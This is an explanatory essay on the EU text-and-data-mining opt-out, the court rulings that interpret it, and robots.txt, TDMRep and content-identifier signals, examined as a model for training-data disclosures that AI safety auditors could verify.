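# The EU text-and-data-mining opt-out as a model for training-data disclosure that safety auditors can rely on

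## What an opt-out says, what a disclosure says and what an auditor checks

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text, images or other data to produce information such as patterns and correlations. In the European Union, the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, and AI developers rely on that permission to train models on web pages. Under Article 4 of the directive, the permission does not apply where the rightholder has expressly reserved the use, which for online content typically means posting a notice that software can read. Most people call this notice an opt-out, though lawyers call it a rights reservation.

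The opt-out is a working, if contested, example of a machine-readable statement about training data that has legal force. Safety auditors, the people or bodies independent of a developer who check claims about a model's dangers and safeguards, also need statements about training data. They may want to know whether a model was trained on virology papers, or on the test questions its developer later used to show that it was safe. For most leading models, they have little evidence except the developer's word. How much the opt-out's design could help depends on what happens to a web page before a model is trained on it, and on who can know what happened.

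### One page on its way into a model

Common Crawl is a non-profit that publishes an open archive of the web. On 15 October 2021 its crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, fetched a recipe for peanut butter and jam crème brûlée from a British recipe site. A site owner can ask the crawler to stay away by adding two lines to a file called robots.txt, which Common Crawl's *CCBot* page gives as `User-agent: CCBot` followed by `Disallow: /`. By Common Crawl's count, the archive for November 2026 alone holds 2.2 billion pages.

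The crawl is the first point at which somebody can make a record, and Common Crawl makes a good one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, explains that Common Crawl's raw archive files hold each page's full code and details of the request. Since August 2016 Common Crawl has also stored the robots.txt files its crawler reads, so a researcher can look up a site's instructions to crawlers around the time of a visit.

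Hugging Face then turned Common Crawl's archives into FineWeb, a public dataset of English web text. The *FineWeb Datasheet* reproduces the recipe's entry, which contains the text, the page's address, the time of the crawl to the second, the path to the archive file, a score of 0.95 for being in English, and a length of 69 tokens (the words or pieces of words that language models process). Anyone can use the entry to trace the text back to the page.

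A derived dataset can easily lose the record of where its text came from. *Ultra FineWeb*, which is derived from FineWeb, has three columns, for the text, a quality score and the source, and the source in every row is just "FineWeb". It drops each page's address and date. This loss wasn't technically necessary, since a related dataset, *Ultra FineWeb L1*, keeps the address, the crawl date and the archive's own identifier for each page.

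Filtering removes most crawled pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model whose full training process the Allen Institute for AI has published. Rules against spam, adult content, odd lengths, repetition and non-English text cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion, about one document in 26.

Filtering is probably the most interesting step for a safety auditor, because "we took the dangerous material out" is a claim about it. Filtering usually means deleting, so the evidence tends to be lost. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), a paper on search models, describes keeping all of the roughly 1.4 billion text pairs, attaching the filter results to each one, and applying those results only at training time. Nobody should publish rejected bioweapons text, but a developer could keep the identifiers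 and filter results without the text. By contrast, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that a model analysed the developers' web data "to detect policy-prohibited data", which gives an auditor no rejected pages to examine.

The remaining data goes into pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns by predicting text. A list of datasets is a poor guide to this phase because two pages from the same dataset can have very different weight. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, repeated the web pages that scored highest for quality up to seven times and dropped the lowest-scoring ones. The order of the data is a fuller record. *SwaFlow* (2026), which presents a suite of experimental language models, provides that order, along with code that regenerates the data used at any training step. Even the Olmo 3 release falls a little short of this, because a footnote describes its published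 training mixes as reconstructions of what the team sampled during the actual runs.

After that, the recipe becomes hard to trace. Olmo 3 went through a further phase on 100 billion tokens, much of it synthetic, including question-and-answer sets built from Reddit and Wikipedia. A recipe processed this way might become a few quiz questions with hardly a phrase in common with the original page. A search for the old wording would miss them, and only a record linking each rewrite to its source would help. The last phase, post-training, uses worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with rewards for success. For this phase, it is useful to record who or what wrote each example and for what purpose. Much of this material was never on a public web page, so no robots.txt file ever applied to it.

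### Signal, disclosure and verification

The phrase "machine-readable transparency" conflates permission signals, disclosures and verification, which happen at different points on this route and between different people. A rightholder sends a permission signal to a developer, for example through the two lines in robots.txt. A developer makes a disclosure to the public, a regulator or an auditor, for example by stating that the training data included FineWeb but left out every site that had opted out. Verification is the check that the disclosure is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, defines it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.

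*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, shows how an opt-out can lead to a disclosure. The developers looked for websites whose robots.txt files blocked popular AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from FineWeb and its multilingual sister dataset. They did so for every crawl back to 2013, including copies made before the site owner had added the block. Then they published how much they had removed. The robots.txt blocks are the site owners' instructions, and the published counts are the developers' own account of following them. An outsider could check that account by rerunning the filter and comparing the results, because both source datasets are public.

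A rightholder makes a reservation by writing "do not mine this". The reservation may have no effect, because the writer does not own the rights or has put the notice where no software looks, but it is hard to see how it could be false. A disclosure can be false, because a developer who writes "we removed this" is reporting an event on its own servers that nobody else observed. The filter may have failed, copies of the same text may have come in from other sites, or the developer may be lying.

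Rightholders and developers also have different incentives. Rightholders want developers to notice the opt-out, so they have every reason to make it clear. But *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that fully disclosing training data can invite copyright and privacy suits, and that a developer may rationally prefer the smaller penalty for not complying with a disclosure rule.

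Common Crawl is an archive, not an AI developer, but its dispute with news publishers shows how the statement "we removed this" can mislead. In July 2023 The New York Times asked it to remove Times articles, and that November a spokesperson for the paper said it was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Two years later the journalist Alex Reisner found many Times articles still in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), denied that it had lied to anyone. He explained that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves pages it has been asked to remove out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. A "no captures" search result,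 he wrote, reflects how the index works, "not what is stored internally".

Even if Skrenta is right on every point, a publisher who ran that search to find out whether its articles had been removed would have come away more confident in a false belief. Press Gazette reports that lawyers for DCN, a trade body for publishers, have been examining whether Common Crawl's statements could amount to "fraudulent or negligent misrepresentations". A site owner who adds two lines to robots.txt to opt out runs very little risk of being accused of misrepresentation.

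### How much a developer can hand over

A disclosure can range from one paragraph to several trillion tokens. Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the developer produces, from documents about the data to the data itself.

The lightest kind of documentation describes the dataset's size and sources, whether it includes personal or synthetic data, and how the developer cleaned it. OpenAI's summary under AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post one, lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. This description is so general that most of its competitors could post it too. Shen and colleagues add a second kind, documentation of the supply chain, which covers who collected the data, under what licence, through which vendors, and what the people who labelled it were paid. For example,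 Ettinger and colleagues write that the crawler that gathered their 238 million PDF files identified itself as AI2Bot, followed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. An auditor could not confirm any of this, or any claims about consent and wages, by questioning the finished model.

The next step after documentation is access. With membership access, someone can submit a document and learn whether the training data contain it. Common Crawl's search tool works in roughly this way for its archive, and its "no captures" result shows a limit of the method, because the reliability of the answer depends on how complete and accurate the index is. Someone needs access to the data themselves to verify the answers.

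Subset access means access to a portion of the data, or to the prompts that a developer used to generate synthetic text. Ettinger and colleagues published a sample of about 150 billion tokens, under 3 per cent of their full mix, for experiments that use little compute. Someone with only the sample could judge the general character of the data quite well but would very likely miss a few dozen dangerous documents among billions.

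Full access covers everything, as with Olmo 3 or the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose developers keep a public list of all their training datasets with versions and licences.

Even an auditor who has the whole dataset must check whether the developer used the listed data (inclusion) and whether it used anything else (completeness). Shen and colleagues call these precision and recall, and consider recall very difficult to verify for anyone who does not already know which missing data to test for. Safety claims depend heavily on completeness. "We did not train on this" is a claim about everything in the training set, so a list of what went in can establish it only if the list is complete. The methods for testing such claims against the model itself also have limits.

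Publication alone will also not be enough for the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so independent auditors should examine them privately and publish their conclusions. They grade audits on four levels according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out material deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. How much a developer discloses therefore doesn't determine how sure an auditor can be, because even a long public disclosure can rest entirely on the developer's own claims.

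### Four questions for any disclosure

An auditor should rely on a disclosure to the extent that they can find it, interpret it without guessing, check it, and count on consequences if it is false.

AB 2013 prescribes no common format and asks only that developers post their summaries on their own websites, so an auditor who wants to compare ten models has to search ten sites and read summaries written in ten different ways. Many disclosures are also too vague to interpret. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) scores vendors' answers to questions about training data on a three-point scale. It gave the lowest score to a seller of object-detection software that said it had gathered its datasets "with proprietary methods" and had trained on them "legally and exceeding industry best-practice standards". It gave the top score to specific answers, such as one from the maker of a writing tool, which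 said it trains on a random sample of text from free accounts after removing identifying details. That answer is much better, but it is still only the vendor's description of itself, and an auditor would need records from inside the pipeline to know whether the details were removed.

A disclosure can pass the other three questions and still fail the fourth. A vitamin figure on a food label is easy to find and read, and any competent laboratory can test it. Yet when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples in 1994, 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, according to Shen and colleagues. The FDA and its counterpart at the Department of Agriculture stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA secured two court injunctions over misleading labels.

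Penalties can also encourage companies to declare too much. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, sesame appeared on more ingredient lists, since makers were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than for omitting it. AI developers can also reduce their risk of a penalty by making broad disclosures. In its AB 2013 statement, which covers products from Search to YouTube to Gemini, Google says its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright".

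## The EU copyright exception for data mining and how courts read it

Developers copy a work several times to train a model on it. The crawler saves the page, the filters load it, and the training run reads it in. Under EU law, each copy needs the rightholder's permission unless an exception applies. Articles 3 and 4 of the 2019 copyright directive created two exceptions for text and data mining, which member states had to write into their own copyright law. *Useful extracts from the EU CDSM Directive*, a page from W3C, the web's main standards body, reproduces both articles and their recitals, the numbered, non-binding explanations at the start of an EU law that guide its interpretation.

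The opt-out is one condition of Article 4 and has no effect outside it. A developer with a licence can ignore it, and so can a university doing research under Article 3. If training a model did not count as "mining", an AI company would need permission or another exception for every protected work it used, whether or not the rightsholder had opted out.

### Does training count as mining?

Article 2 of the directive defines mining broadly, as "any automated analytical technique" that draws information out of digital text or data. Training a language model fits this definition fairly well, because the model learns which words tend to follow which. There is still some doubt, because an AI company that trains a model on ten thousand novels gets a system that can write novels, rather than a research finding about them.

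German courts have been cautious about applying the exception to training itself. In GEMA v OpenAI, a case about song lyrics, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that the German version of Article 4 covers the copying needed to assemble training data but not the copying involved in training the model. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's public law database, the court reasoned that training does more than prepare for mining. A month later, the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled on an image dataset. Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training* points out that the court deliberately confined its reasoning to the steps before training.

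The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has now been asked whether the mining exception permits training on protected works, in Like Company v Google, its first case about generative AI. Before the Court decides an important case, one of its Advocates General, who are independent advisers, may propose a ruling. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) takes the view that the exception does, as a rule, permit such training. However, Szpunar considered the training questions hypothetical in that case, and warned that on hypothetical matters he would sometimes give "a provisional view only".

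The Advocate General's opinion, delivered on 3 November 2026, does not bind the judges. They had only begun deliberating when the CJEU published its press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, still lists the case as under deliberation. The Court often follows its Advocates General, so a developer can reasonably plan on Article 4 covering training, but can't yet be sure that it will.

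### Who may mine, and on what terms

Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, hospitals that do research, libraries and museums, when they mine for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out of it, and under Article 7 of the directive they cannot override it by contract. A research organisation may work with a private partner, but to stop companies from using the exception indirectly, the drafters excluded any organisation that a company controls closely enough to get preferential access to the results.

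The Hamburg case shows how far Article 3 can reach. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. The law firm Hogan Lovells' case note, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, describes the dataset as suitable for training generative AI. The firm's note on the appeal, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, records that the court let LAION rely on the research exception. An opt-out therefore wouldn't have stopped LAION, however it was worded. But the dataset consists of links and captions, so a company that trains on it has to download the pictures itself and rely on Article 4 for those copies.

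Anyone may rely on Article 4 for any purpose, including profit. Unlike Article 3, it also covers computer programs, which matters for models that write code. The permission holds only where the rightholder has not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content publicly available online. Under the stricter Recital 18, the only appropriate means for online content are machine-readable ones, "including metadata and terms and conditions of a website or a service". For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough.

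Neither article requires a miner to record which reservations it found or when it looked, or to report to anyone. Recital 18 leaves it to rightholders to take measures to ensure that miners respect their reservations. Common Crawl keeps its archive of robots.txt files voluntarily. An auditor may therefore be unable to tell from a developer's records whether it honoured every opt-out or none.

### Lawful access

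Both exceptions apply only to works the miner can lawfully access. Under recital 14, a research body has lawful access to open-access publications, material it subscribes to and anything freely available online. Recital 18 contains a similar rule for Article 4 and expressly includes works the rightholder has put on the open web.

Szpunar's opinion partly defines the condition. As Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten*, a developer may not gather training data from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and papers), and may not circumvent technical protection measures. These limits protect publishers even if they never opted out.

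Lawful access is hard to audit after the fact. The text of a novel from a shadow library can be identical to the text from a licensed e-book, so neither the model nor the cleaned dataset will necessarily show which one the developer used. To find out, an auditor needs a record of where the file came from and when. A safety auditor would want the same record to check, for example, whether a developer took its biology papers from an open repository or a restricted collection.

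### How long a miner may keep its copies

Articles 3 and 4 set different rules for keeping copies after mining. Under Article 3(2), a research body must store its copies securely and may retain them for scientific research, "including for the verification of research results". Recital 15 allows member states to appoint trusted bodies to store them. Under Article 4(2), a miner may keep copies only for as long as they are needed for mining. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act requires miners to delete their copies after that point.

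Suppose a developer in Germany finishes pre-training in March, releases the model in June and lets an auditor in the following January. The auditor wants to search the training data for papers on making viruses more transmissible. If the developer relied on Article 4 and considers its mining finished, it should have deleted its copies months ago. It could then truthfully tell the auditor that copyright law required it to delete the data.

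There are two arguments for keeping the data. The practical one is that developers reuse their data for the next model, so the mining is rarely over. This is plausible for a large company that keeps training new models, but much less so for one that trains a single model and stops. The other argument is that an audit is itself mining. Running software over a trillion words to find out how much virology they contain means using an automated technique to analyse text and generate information, which is what Article 2 describes. On that reading, a developer that kept its copies for an audit would be keeping them for mining. The argument is decent, but the courts haven't tested it in any of the main rulings on the opt-out, and a cautious lawyer might still recommend deletion.

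The limit applies to copies of works. A web address, a crawl date, a filter score and a digital fingerprint of a page are facts about the page, and recital 9 confirms that nobody needs copyright permission to mine mere facts. A developer can therefore delete the text and keep a log of these facts. An auditor who already has a particular paper can use the fingerprints to check whether an exact copy was in the data, but can't use them to find dangerous papers they don't already know about, because an ordinary fingerprint doesn't show what a text is about.

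University auditors are in a somewhat better position because Article 3 would let them mine even works whose owners have opted out, and keep their copies to verify the results. They would still need lawful access to the developer's data. Recital 14 lists open-access policies, contracts with rightholders, free online content and "other lawful means", and it isn't clear that a dataset handed over by an AI company qualifies.

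### From a condition to a duty

Before the EU's 2024 AI Act, a developer that ignored an opt-out risked a lawsuit if the rightholder found out. Article 53(1)(c) of the Act adds a duty that applies whether or not anyone finds out. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must provide for identifying and complying with reservations under Article 4, including through "state-of-the-art technologies". Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) sets this duty beside the one in Article 53(1)(d), which requires providers to publish a summary of their training content.

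The policy duty is useful because a regulator can ask how a company detects opt-outs without first proving that the company copied a particular photograph. But a policy describes what a company intends to do, and its crawler could still fail to read robots.txt after a software update. The duty also falls on companies that put models on the market, and it is not clear that this includes LAION, which published a dataset. A provider that buys or downloads a dataset depends on whether somebody else's crawler detected the opt-outs, perhaps years earlier.

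Lawyers disagree about what the duty means for models trained abroad. Copyright is territorial, so if a company crawls the web and trains its model in the United States, US law governs the copying, and the national laws that implement Article 4 don't apply. The Kluwer article concludes that such a company doesn't infringe Article 4 by offering the finished model in Europe, provided that no further mining takes place there. The legal scholar Alexander Peukert calls this the "minimalist" solution. Yet recital 106 of the AI Act applies the policy duty to every provider on the EU market, wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage by training under laxer rules. The "maximalist" reading applies the recital literally and accepts that EU copyright standards will then govern copying in the United States.

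Minimalists object that the maximalist reading disregards a basic principle of copyright and rests on a recital, which cannot create obligations on its own. The best answer is that the AI Act does not extend copyright but sets conditions for selling a product in the EU, much as food law can regulate how a foreign farm uses pesticides on produce bound for Europe. A US developer could then breach the AI Act without infringing anyone's copyright, and the Commission could act against it while the rightholder could not. Milejska (2026) finds that the conflict between territoriality and the EU's ambition to set global AI standards leaves developers outside the Union in legal uncertainty, and counts the enforceability of the opt-out among the key issues.

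The same approach suits a disclosure rule for safety. A rule that applies when a model enters the market covers training in any country, and an auditor has no reason to care where the training took place.

### What form must a reservation take?

The directive does not define "machine-readable". In a weak sense, any web page qualifies, because software can load its text. In a stronger sense, called "machine-actionable" here, software must be able to find the reservation, interpret it and apply it without human judgment. The courts have mostly moved towards the stronger sense, though not consistently.

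**Kneschke v LAION.** In 2021 LAION downloaded a picture by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke from an agency's website to check with an existing AI model whether the picture matched its caption. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, barred users from using "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" to access the site or its content "for any purpose", according to *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, a report by the law firm CMS. The terms gave downloading, indexing, scraping and caching as examples, but did not mention text and data mining.

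The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 under the research exception, so it did not need to decide whether this reservation was valid. It suggested that the reservation probably was valid, because language models can process ordinary prose. The court pointed to the phrase "state-of-the-art technologies" in the AI Act, and thought it inconsistent to let developers build ever better text-reading models under the data-mining exception while excusing them from using such models to read a notice.

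On appeal in December 2025, the Higher Regional Court kept the outcome but took the opposite view of the notice. It agreed that a general ban on automated access covered what LAION had done. But it held that software must be able to interpret the words, not just capture them, so that an automated process leaves the protected content alone. *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by the digital policy organisation Open Future, traces this reading to the explanatory memorandum of the German law, which aims to let mining run automatically. The judges applied the test to the technology of late 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, and Kneschke failed to show that software of that time could have interpreted the agency's terms.

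That date limits the ruling considerably. Open Future doubts that a court would decide the same way on identical facts from 2025, and the doubt is stronger for facts from 2026. The ruling may not be final even for facts from 2021. The appeal court expressly allowed a further appeal because of the fundamental importance of the questions, according to heise online's *AI Training*. Preiss (2025) reported in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals* that Kneschke confirmed he was bringing one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to a court notice in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026).

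**DPG Media v HowardsHome.** HowardsHome, a Dutch media-monitoring service, scraped the sites of several news publishers. The publishers' robots.txt files blocked a few named AI bots, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, but not HowardsHome's bot. In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that the publishers had not validly reserved their rights against HowardsHome. According to Open Future, the court required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice. It did not require any one technical standard. The bots named in the publishers' files could act on the reservation, but the files gave other bots no instruction, so a rightholder using this method has to know every unwanted bot in advance.

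BoligPortal, a Danish home-rental site, prohibited scraping in a data policy on an ordinary web page. In October 2025 the Danish Maritime and Commercial Court accepted the policy as an appropriate reservation and granted a preliminary injunction against ReData, a company that had scraped the site. The Danish Eastern High Court lifted the injunction on 12 May 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, the court reasoned that a reservation is machine-readable only if the automated processes typical of scraping recognise it and do not use the content. ReData could therefore rely on the mining exception. Hogan Lovells lists an appeal as pending.

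The word "typical" favors scrapers. If the test is what scrapers usually do rather than what they could easily do, an industry that never reads terms of use can cite that habit as the reason the terms don't count. By May 2026, an inexpensive language model could read a Danish data policy and determine whether it prohibited scraping. Szpunar's version seems fairer. According to Cornelißen, he accepts robots.txt and Google's own opt-out setting, Google-Extended, and thinks that a reservation in the terms of use could also suffice if current crawlers reliably understand it. This doesn't settle whether "current crawlers" means the best available or the ones in common use.

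The case for accepting opt-outs written in plain language is stronger than the two appeal rulings suggest. Recital 18 names a website's terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means, and most terms and conditions are prose. Article 4(3) introduces machine-readable means with "such as", which normally leaves room for alternatives, and a recital can't narrow the article it explains. A photographer or small publisher can also write a sentence far more easily than edit a file on a server that somebody else may control, and the companies that most want this content sell software that can interpret plain language.

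However, LAION argued on appeal that software must be able to locate a restriction, understand it and classify it correctly without risk of misinterpretation. Locating a reservation is difficult because it may be in the terms of use, in a privacy policy or, as in LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), in the site's imprint, the legal notice that German websites carry. Classifying it can be harder. Read literally, the agency's ban in the LAION case also excluded search engines, which an agency that sells pictures is very unlikely to have wanted, so a model could understand every word of the notice and still have to guess what the agency meant.

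On balance, a miner with modern tools should have to respect a clear opt-out sentence in an obvious place. Courts that refuse to require this are relying on a difficulty, that of reading such sentences with software, which has largely gone away. This argument doesn't extend to vague or buried sentences. The same distinction applies to what developers write about their own data. An auditor's software can load a web page where a developer describes a model's training data as "publicly available data", but it can't check that phrase against a list of dangerous sources.

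### Is an opt-out a forbidden formality?

Some copyright scholars object to the whole opt-out mechanism. Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, prohibits countries from making the enjoyment or exercise of an author's rights depend on any formality. The rule exists because authors can lose their rights by overlooking one. Before the United States joined the convention in 1989, for example, an author who published a book there without a copyright notice could lose the copyright altogether. The opt-out looks a lot like a formality, because under Article 4 of the EU directive an author who does nothing loses the power to refuse commercial mining, and on the stricter rulings so does an author who refuses in ordinary Danish.

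The objectors can also cite Soulier and Doke (2016), in which the CJEU ruled against a French scheme that let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The court referred to the Berne rule in its reasoning.

Defenders of Article 4 reply that the opt-out only limits an exception to copyright. It does not determine whether an author has copyright, which arises automatically and covers every other use of the work without any notice. The EU could have created a broader exception with no opt-out, as it did for research, and it would be strange if giving authors an extra power made the law illegal. The treaty also offers a precedent in Article 10bis, which lets countries allow the press to reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the right to do so is "expressly reserved". Unlike Article 4,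 the French scheme was not based on an exception in EU law.

This reply works only if the EU could have allowed commercial mining without an opt-out. Exceptions to the right to control copying have to pass the Berne Convention's three-step test. They must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Szpunar goes through the three steps and finds nothing that requires a narrower reading of the mining exception. If the Court agrees, the Berne objection will probably fail. But the opt-out very likely helps the exception pass the test, since an author who can refuse is less likely to suffer unreasonable prejudice. The objection therefore becomes stronger if courts make it harder to opt out validly.

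Requiring developers to disclose their training data would not raise this problem, because the convention protects authors from formalities and does not exempt AI companies from administrative requirements.

### A claim with nothing to show for it

Like Company, the claimant in the CJEU case, runs several Hungarian web portals, including a free news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Google's chatbot for a summary of the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and critics who feared for the dolphins, none of which was in the article.

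Like Company alleged that Google had used its articles both to train the models behind the chatbot and to answer users' questions. Szpunar advised the Court to declare the training questions inadmissible, partly because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers. His other reason was that nothing "supports the assumption that Like Company's articles were used" to train the models. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had earlier called the reference "factually murky" and urged the Court to be cautious.

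It's not clear what Like Company could have done better. The chatbot fetches pages from the web while it composes an answer, so even an accurate summary of the dolphin story would not have shown that the story was in the training data. The publisher could have searched its server logs for visits from Google's bots, but a visit would prove that Google read the page, not why. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points to a passage where Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots to index pages for search and to gather them for the chatbot.

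Kneschke could identify his photograph because LAION had published the dataset, so the courts could go straight to the legal questions. GEMA, the German music-rights society, had a different kind of evidence against OpenAI, whose chatbot reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. Only the owners of works that a model has memorised can get this kind of evidence, and a model is much more likely to memorise a famous song than a report about dolphins in Hungary. Other claimants depend on what the developer chooses to reveal.

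A safety auditor who asks whether a model learned from a particular set of virology papers starts from much the same position as Like Company, which lacked evidence that Google had used its pages. A valid opt-out on every page would have strengthened Like Company's legal claim but wouldn't have supplied that evidence. In Cornelißen's account, Szpunar points to the public summary of training content under the AI Act as a way for rightholders to check whether a developer respected their opt-out. The summary would help a small Lake Balaton portal like this one only if it were detailed enough to name the portal.

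## robots.txt and the other opt-out signals in use

In their tests, the courts assume that a rightholder can write a reservation that software can act on. A European Commission consultation has looked at seven of the ways to do this, but on most of the web an opt-out is a few lines in robots.txt. Most of the alternatives are meant to fix something that robots.txt does badly.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

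robots.txt is a plain text file at the top level of a website. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has published a specification for it. An online shop might use this one:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /cart/
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A compliant crawler fetches this file first and checks for rules that apply to it. The first two lines open a group of rules for OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, and `Disallow: /` excludes both from the whole site. The asterisk opens a group for every crawler without a group of its own, which may fetch anything except the shopping cart. The last line is a Content Signal, a format that the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. It allows use in search and refuses AI training. A crawler that isn't programmed to read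 Content Signals skips the line and collects the product pages as if there were no opt-out.

A `Disallow` line keeps a crawler out, while a `Content-Signal` line lets it in but limits what its operator may do with the pages. A shop that wants customers to find it through search but doesn't want its pages used to train models needs a `Content-Signal` line or a complete list of training crawlers to block by name. Few owners have such a list. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) surveyed websites in five European countries. Among sites that opted out by naming crawlers, between 20 per cent (Poland) and 42 per cent (Slovakia) named only one company's crawlers.

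Neither kind of line carries a date, and a crawler acts on whatever it finds on the day it visits. Lawenda checked archived copies of robots.txt for 25 shops on Shoptet, a Czech e-commerce platform. On 23 of them, the line refusing AI training appeared between mid-August and mid-September 2026. If one developer crawled one of those shops in early August and another crawled it in late September, only the second found an opt-out, but both could truthfully say they respect robots.txt. To interpret that claim, an auditor would need to know when the developer read each file and whether it applies later opt-outs to data it has already crawled, as the Apertus team did.

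### The TDM Reservation Protocol

Publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) with Article 4 in mind. According to W3C's *Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol Community Group*, a rightholder can put the reservation in the headers that a server sends with each page, in the page's own HTML, or in a file at a fixed place on the server. The file might look like this:

```
[
  { "location": "/photos/*", "tdm-reservation": 1 },
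  { "location": "/press/*",  "tdm-reservation": 0 }
]
```

The square brackets enclose a list of rules. The first rule applies to every address that begins with `/photos/`, and the 1 means the rightholder reserves the mining rights there. The second applies to the press releases, and the 0 means anyone may mine them. A rule can also have a `tdm-policy` field, which points to a file with contact details and licence terms.

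A TDMRep reservation is closer to what Article 4 describes than a `Disallow` line, because it covers mining rather than visiting and applies to every crawler without naming any. Technology firms still dislike it. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology-industry policy blog, argues that TDMRep adds nothing to robots.txt because both attach rules to locations. This overlooks the difference between visiting and mining. The post's objection about conflicting signals is stronger. If a site's TDMRep file reserves everything while its robots.txt allows GPTBot, a crawler has no obvious way to tell which the owner meant. The policy files are another weakness, since they can contain terms such as a "duty to compensate" that no crawler can carry out by itself.

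Hardly any sites use TDMRep. Lawenda found that between 1 and 173 domains per country had a TDMRep file containing an opt-out, and that TDMRep was the main signal for at most 1.73 per cent of opt-outs. Because so few sites use it, developers have little reason to write software that reads it, which in turn discourages site owners from adopting a signal that crawlers may not read.

### What happens when somebody copies the file

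A robots.txt or TDMRep file applies only to addresses on its own site, so it does not cover copies posted elsewhere. Suppose a photographer uses both files to opt out, and a blogger copies one of her pictures to a blog with no robots.txt. A crawler that reaches the blog finds no opt-out there, and nothing in the picture records hers. A disclosure that appears only on a dataset's web page has the same weakness, because a developer can download the data without the disclosure.

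Rightholder groups want opt-out signals attached to the work itself. CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, favours IPTC metadata, a set of fields inside an image file where news and picture agencies have recorded rights information for more than 20 years. If a blogger copies the original file, the photographer's rights notice is copied with it. CEPIC presents the metadata as a complement to robots.txt and TDMRep, and doesn't want the Commission to treat it as a secondary standard.

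An opt-out notice embedded in a file's metadata often doesn't survive. The Disruptive Competition Project points out that web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files, and that anyone can alter it. It also objects to a newer proposal to add opt-outs to C2PA, a format for recording where a file came from and how people have edited it, because a camera's signature doesn't establish who owns the copyright and attaching the owner's identity could expose journalists and dissidents. These are good reasons not to rely on metadata alone, but weaker reasons to ignore it, because an intact notice in a picture gives a crawler information it could not get from the robots.txt of the site hosting the picture.

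A content identifier avoids the stripping problem because software computes it from the work itself. The leading candidate is the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* explains how it could support a public registry of opt-outs. The photographer uses the software to generate a code from her picture, then records the code and her opt-out in the registry. A developer that has collected the copy from the blog computes a code in the same way and looks it up. The lookup can succeed even if the blogger has renamed, compressed or cropped the picture. If the photographer changes her mind, she can update one registry entry instead of having to find every copy.

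ISCC combines several codes, including one for the content, one for the exact bytes of the file, and one meant to match works with similar meaning. The article describes ISCC as robust to format changes and minor edits. A registry would therefore probably match an original page but not synthetic text that a developer made from it.

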